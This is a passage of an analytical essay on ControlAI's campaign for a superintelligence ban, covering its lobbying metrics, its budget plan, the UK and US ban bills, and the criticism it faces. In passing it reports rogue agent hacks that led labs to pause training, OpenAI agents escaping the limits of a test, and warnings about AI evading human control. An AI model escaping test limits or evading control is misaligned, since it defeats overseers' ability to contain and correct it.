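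These pauses count against Miotti's prediction and against the companies' argument that a lab can't realistically stop alone, since both labs briefly did. But they stopped to repair safeguards after accidents, which is a more modest step than slowing the race. In Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee who testified in Canada, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

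When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. This episode fits Miotti's description of the company better than most of what he cited in June. Gizmodo complained that hedged language let the companies pose as champions of safety without taking much initiative.

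The evidence from September is mixed. Pachocki wrote in an essay that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed, and said "this is a time that calls for extreme caution". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, figures OpenAI released with the essay showed that its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day by mid-August, after modest use at the start of the year. Dean Ball, who had argued against a ban and was by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a real loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act". But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the Trump administration saw a slowdown as dangerous in itself because China would not join.

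The August measures are the clearest evidence against Miotti, because a company interested only in appearances could have chosen something less disruptive. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of jobs involving Astra, an upcoming model, stayed paused until they met those standards.

But Axios pointed out in August that neither company was stopping. Nolan described the two as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers would leave for a more capable rival.

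Progress was already speeding up when Miotti wrote. In June Anthropic reported that the length of the tasks AI models could reliably finish was doubling about every four months, down from every seven. In November the blogger Willison (2026) quoted a prediction, apparently Anthropic's own, that efficiency gains could come even faster as recursive self-improvement approached, because Claude would find them entirely by itself. This supports Miotti, since a company preparing to slow down would hardly advertise it. But it is a forecast, and doesn't measure how the summer's pauses affected the pace of progress.

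Anthropic's public wording has nevertheless become firmer. In its post about the summer's pauses, which Nolan quoted, the company wanted the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". In June it had asked only for the option. But the newer wording doesn't commit Anthropic to anything, and Miotti tells readers to distrust such language. On 1 December, Euronews published *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026). A call for limits is closer to Miotti's demand than anything either company wrote in June, but it is not a commitment.

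So Miotti was wrong that little would change inside the companies, but mostly right that they would keep racing. He responded to the summer's events in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), which asks governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

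## How do Miotti's views shape what ControlAI does, and what has it achieved?

Miotti believes that AI company leaders understate the danger in public, and that most politicians have therefore never heard it described plainly. ControlAI responds by explaining the danger to lawmakers directly. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, an April 2026 appeal to donors by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, sets out the reasoning. By then, ControlAI had met lawmakers more than 300 times, and most of those lawmakers had never had extinction risk explained to them. The three wrote that a single honest conversation was often enough to win someone over.

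At the end of each briefing, ControlAI asks the lawmaker to sign a short public statement, and it counts the signatures. Miotti and his co-authors compare this to a sales funnel, in which a company measures how many customers get from each step to the next. They think they could give one of these numbers to a recent graduate and tell them to "make it go up". Once the number of signatures was growing, ControlAI added a harder target, the number of speeches, articles and interviews in which a lawmaker it had briefed mentioned AI extinction risk or preventing superintelligence. The UK count was 21 in April. A speech about job losses doesn't count, and Miotti and his co-authors consider staff time spent on such topics a failure.

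ControlAI's best evidence that this works without political insiders comes from Canada. One employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers there in about half a year, and several parliamentary hearings followed. After nine months the total had passed 120, according to ControlAI, which names Samuel Buteau as the head of its Canadian work. But Buteau had been an AI researcher for over ten years and had worked on safety with Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most famous scientists, so his success is weak evidence of how a recent graduate would do.

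ControlAI also tries to reach lawmakers through their voters. By April some 30,000 people had used its online tools to send more than 200,000 messages to their representatives, mostly in the US. It briefs online creators too, and helps them make videos about superintelligence. By then it had worked with creators 14 times, sometimes for pay, including the science communicator Hank Green and the animation channel Rational Animations.

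Miotti and his co-authors don't say which of these collaborations ControlAI paid for. This matters because they expect governments to act only when the pressure seems to come from many places. If a creator doesn't disclose a payment, viewers can't tell whether the video is independent or part of ControlAI's campaign.

### What the lawmakers signed

ControlAI began briefing lawmakers in November 2024. The number of UK supporters passed 100 in December 2025, as The Epoch Times reported, and was above 110 in April 2026. By August, ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, listed more than 125 supporters in the UK and more than 30 in Canada. The group had by then briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries.

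The British supporters did not endorse a ban. Their statement cites expert warnings about extinction, praises specialised AI and warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". But it asks the government only to keep a promise to "introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The promise comes from Labour's election manifesto, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). A Labour MP could therefore sign without going beyond party policy, and a licensing system would satisfy the request without prohibiting anything. ControlAI's home page displays the number of signatories just below a call for prohibition, so a visitor could easily mistake them for supporters of a ban.

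A letter of 11 September 2026 is better evidence of support for what Miotti actually wants. More than 70 MPs and peers signed it, asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on building superintelligence in the UK and to use the country's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. They make up about one in twenty members of the Commons and Lords.

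### The British and American bills

The letter supported the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Sobel had introduced three days earlier. ControlAI wrote the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK and create criminal offences to enforce the ban. It would also restrict the precursors to superintelligence and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

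Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the bill's definition, which covers systems that could seriously damage national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". This definition is closer to what Miotti fears than any comparison with human test scores, and it avoids the argument over which cognitive tasks a system must outperform humans at. But a regulator would have to decide whether a system could do these things before anyone had seen it try.

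The bill has little chance of passing. Sobel introduced it under a rule that lets backbench MPs make a short case for a new law, and such bills rarely succeed without government support. The government refused to back Sobel's bill, though Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Parliament scheduled the next debate on the bill for 13 November. ControlAI says it has briefed the prime minister's office, so lack of awareness was not the obstacle in this case.

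In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders announced plans for a ban on 3 September and published the text with Representative Greg Casar on 23 September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reported penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases and gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress.

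The American definition is much broader than Miotti's. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, this definition might cover the best models already on sale. It also includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to ControlAI's British wording.

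Miotti has called both bills a first. He titled one post "First Bill Introduced to Ban Superintelligent AI", which fits Sobel's bill, and a later one "The First American Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI Is Here", which fits the Sanders–Casar bill. Sanders announced his plan five days before Sobel spoke in Parliament, but Sobel introduced a bill first.

There is no good evidence that ControlAI helped write the American bill. The group had said it was working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, and it has its own American draft. Both bills also restrict "precursors" to superintelligence, which may be a sign of shared ideas. But Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) doesn't mention ControlAI, and Sanders gave a different reason for acting, that the industry's own leaders "acknowledge they are losing control".

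The Office of Rep. Lieu lists ControlAI among the backers of a different American bill, the Kill Switch Act, which would give the government a way to intervene quickly when an AI system goes rogue. In the UK, ControlAI helped with Sobel's similar amendment. Both measures are far weaker than a ban, and Miotti and his co-authors warn in their appeal that politicians will be tempted by half-measures. ControlAI evidently thinks some half-measures are worth having in the meantime.

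### What else alarmed the lawmakers?

ControlAI deserves much of the credit for the British bill because it wrote the text. ControlAI's effect on opinion in Parliament is harder to separate from the effects of other events.

ControlAI claims to have prompted two debates in the House of Lords, apparently those of January 2026. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened the second, on an international moratorium on superintelligence, by thanking ControlAI for "the support it is giving me" (Hansard 2026, the official record), which is direct evidence of influence. In the first, though, Lord Fairfax of Cameron based his question on a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about autonomous AI systems that might evade human control (Hansard 2026).

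ControlAI had its first 100 British signatures four months before Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos in April 2026, so alarm over the model can't explain them. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is harder to rule out as a cause because it came only two months before the hundredth signature, although ControlAI had been holding briefings for nearly a year by then. The campaign also relied on other people's work from the start. Miotti and his co-authors say they were helped a great deal by the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company chiefs called extinction risk a global priority.

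Support for an outright ban came after an alarming summer. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test, and a Commons committee made this the first subject of its letter to the AI minister on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Burnham also faced questions in Parliament that month after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years above 10%, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Many of the 70 might have been ready to sign something by then anyway, but ControlAI had a bill ready for them to support.

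### Would $50 million be enough?

Miotti wants to repeat the British campaign on a much larger scale. With about $50 million a year, ControlAI would hire around 18 people to brief the US Congress and six to work on state legislatures. It would match its British effort in every other G7 country and in the EU's institutions, and spend roughly $16 million on advertising. Miotti and his co-authors estimate about a 10% chance of an international ban with this budget, and about 30% with $500 million.

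They think this is cheap for a political campaign because almost nobody opposes them, whereas Americans spent roughly $400 million fighting over abortion in 2024. Practically everyone does want to avoid extinction, but the main disagreement is about the danger and the remedy. Critics such as Dean Ball and Jerry Kaplan doubt that a ban is the right way to prevent extinction, or that the danger is real. By ControlAI's own figures, about half of the British lawmakers it briefed supported its campaign. That is an impressive rate for a cold approach, but the other half had heard the same case and didn't sign even the mild version. Some may avoid signing things in general, but lack of awareness can't be the only obstacle.

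One reader asked whether the next people ControlAI hired would get as many meetings as the first. Miotti expected them to do at least as well, because the briefings keep improving and each supporter makes the next easier to win. In five months, roughly one employee had met 18 members of Congress. At that rate, 18 employees would need more than eight months to meet all 535 members. The plan allows three to six months, so it depends on new hires getting meetings faster.

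In Britain, ControlAI gained about 100 supporters in its first 13 months and about 25 in the next eight, which doesn't match the acceleration Miotti describes. By then it was also working on a bill, so the slowdown may reflect a change of priorities, but it's equally possible that the most receptive lawmakers signed first.

The public campaign has a similar problem. ControlAI had 180,000 email subscribers in April and hoped to reach 2 million supporters within a year. About 2% of subscribers, or some 3,600 people, act each time it asks them to contact a lawmaker. The authors are confident that this rate wouldn't fall tenfold as the list grew. If it did, a list of 2 million would produce about 4,000 people who act, hardly more than now.

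They assume that people must see an advertising message seven to ten times to remember it. They cautiously estimate that the budget would pay for showing every American adult an advert only about three times, so they would do better to aim at a tenth of adults and reach each about 30 times.

The 10% figure drew the most criticism. Readers objected that the authors had no forecasting record and admitted in a footnote to producing the odds "mostly by gut feeling". One of Miotti's co-authors explained that two of them had separately guessed similar numbers. The authors also changed the post's title, which had highlighted the 10% chance.

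The footnote lists what would have to go right. ControlAI must keep a healthy culture while growing very fast, its advertising estimates must hold, and it must continue raising money. Superintelligence must become one of the ten most important issues in the US and two or three other major countries. Governments must then act on the right understanding of the danger. Finally, the US and China must both join a ban, or the countries supporting it must be strong enough to deter any country that stays out.

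For an overall chance of 10%, each of these six steps needs, on average, about a two-in-three chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have. That seems generous for the last step. The plan concentrates on the G7 because ControlAI is confident that it can influence democracies and has no comparable method for China.

Some readers feared that the campaign would backfire. They argued that early warnings about AI had helped inspire the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that a government that learned how powerful AI might become could decide to build it first. The co-author answered that Altman, an entrepreneur, and Amodei, a researcher, had each done what such people usually do. A democracy, he said, involves many people in its decisions and should be more cautious. This is a reasonable point about legislatures, but governments have also built secret weapons programmes. ControlAI's safest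 defence is that most of the governments that matter already know AI is powerful, so it can warn them of the danger without making them much more tempted to build it.

Others thought ControlAI should put at least 90% of its growth into the US. ControlAI replied that the US would get more new policy staff than any other country and 60% of the advertising money, but that two or three determined middle powers could start negotiations that the US later took over. So far ControlAI has had its best results in middle powers, and it has not yet shown that success in the UK influences US policy.

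### Has ControlAI been candid?

ControlAI presents plain speaking as its main advantage over the rest of the AI safety movement, so an accusation of dishonesty is especially damaging. A critic on the forum LessWrong wrote that ControlAI's leadership "has been quite consistently deceptive" and had strategically conflated extinction risk with other concerns. Miotti quoted the charge in his reply but did not name the critic. In another comment, he complained that Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had made "vague accusations against ControlAI for years", and asked for links to specific wrongdoing. Miotti's description is an opponent's summary, so it is a poor basis for judging Habryka's views.

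The critics' best evidence is ControlAI's early history. Between October 2023 and the middle of 2024 it ran three campaigns, including one against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings made with AI. Someone who joined that campaign might not have guessed that its organisers' main fear was human extinction. Miotti and his co-authors say the campaign was sincere, that they still want laws against deepfakes, and that they have worked only on extinction risk since the end of 2024.

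Miotti answered the accusation with a dated list of public statements about extinction, from Connor Leahy addressing the House of Lords in September 2023 to Miotti's own BBC and Spectator appearances in May 2026. He also pointed to his 2023 TIME op-ed. This is good evidence that ControlAI's leaders never hid their main concern. But the list has no entries between October 2023 and October 2024, a period that includes the whole deepfake campaign. Miotti offered only "a few examples", so the gap doesn't prove that they stopped talking publicly about extinction, but it leaves open whether they used a popular issue to gain support for a different one.

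The charge is much weaker against the present campaign. Its British statement mentions extinction in the first sentence, and staff get credit for a lawmaker's speech only if it is about extinction. The problem with the signatures remains, because ControlAI is clear about the danger but less clear about how few of its supporters have endorsed its remedy.

Miotti also sees ControlAI's narrow focus as a way to avoid strengthening people who oppose technology in general. When a reader asked what ControlAI would do if such a faction grew powerful and banned other things, he called this "a bad outcome, although a better one than extinction" and said that avoiding it was one reason for talking only about superintelligence. He and his co-authors cite environmentalism as an example of a movement that lost its focus. They think it welcomed anyone with warm feelings about nature and so ended up opposing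 nuclear power, which would have helped the climate.

Miotti has control over his staff's public statements but not over his allies' goals. Sanders, the most prominent American supporter of a ban, also wants to pause advanced AI, and in a statement from his office he attacked "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". That complaint is about who holds power, and it would remain even if superintelligence were perfectly safe. Casar, though, said he was excited about medical breakthroughs from AI, so the bill's sponsors are not opposed to technology in general. But if supporters of a ban win, ControlAI will have only a small say in where the restrictions stop.
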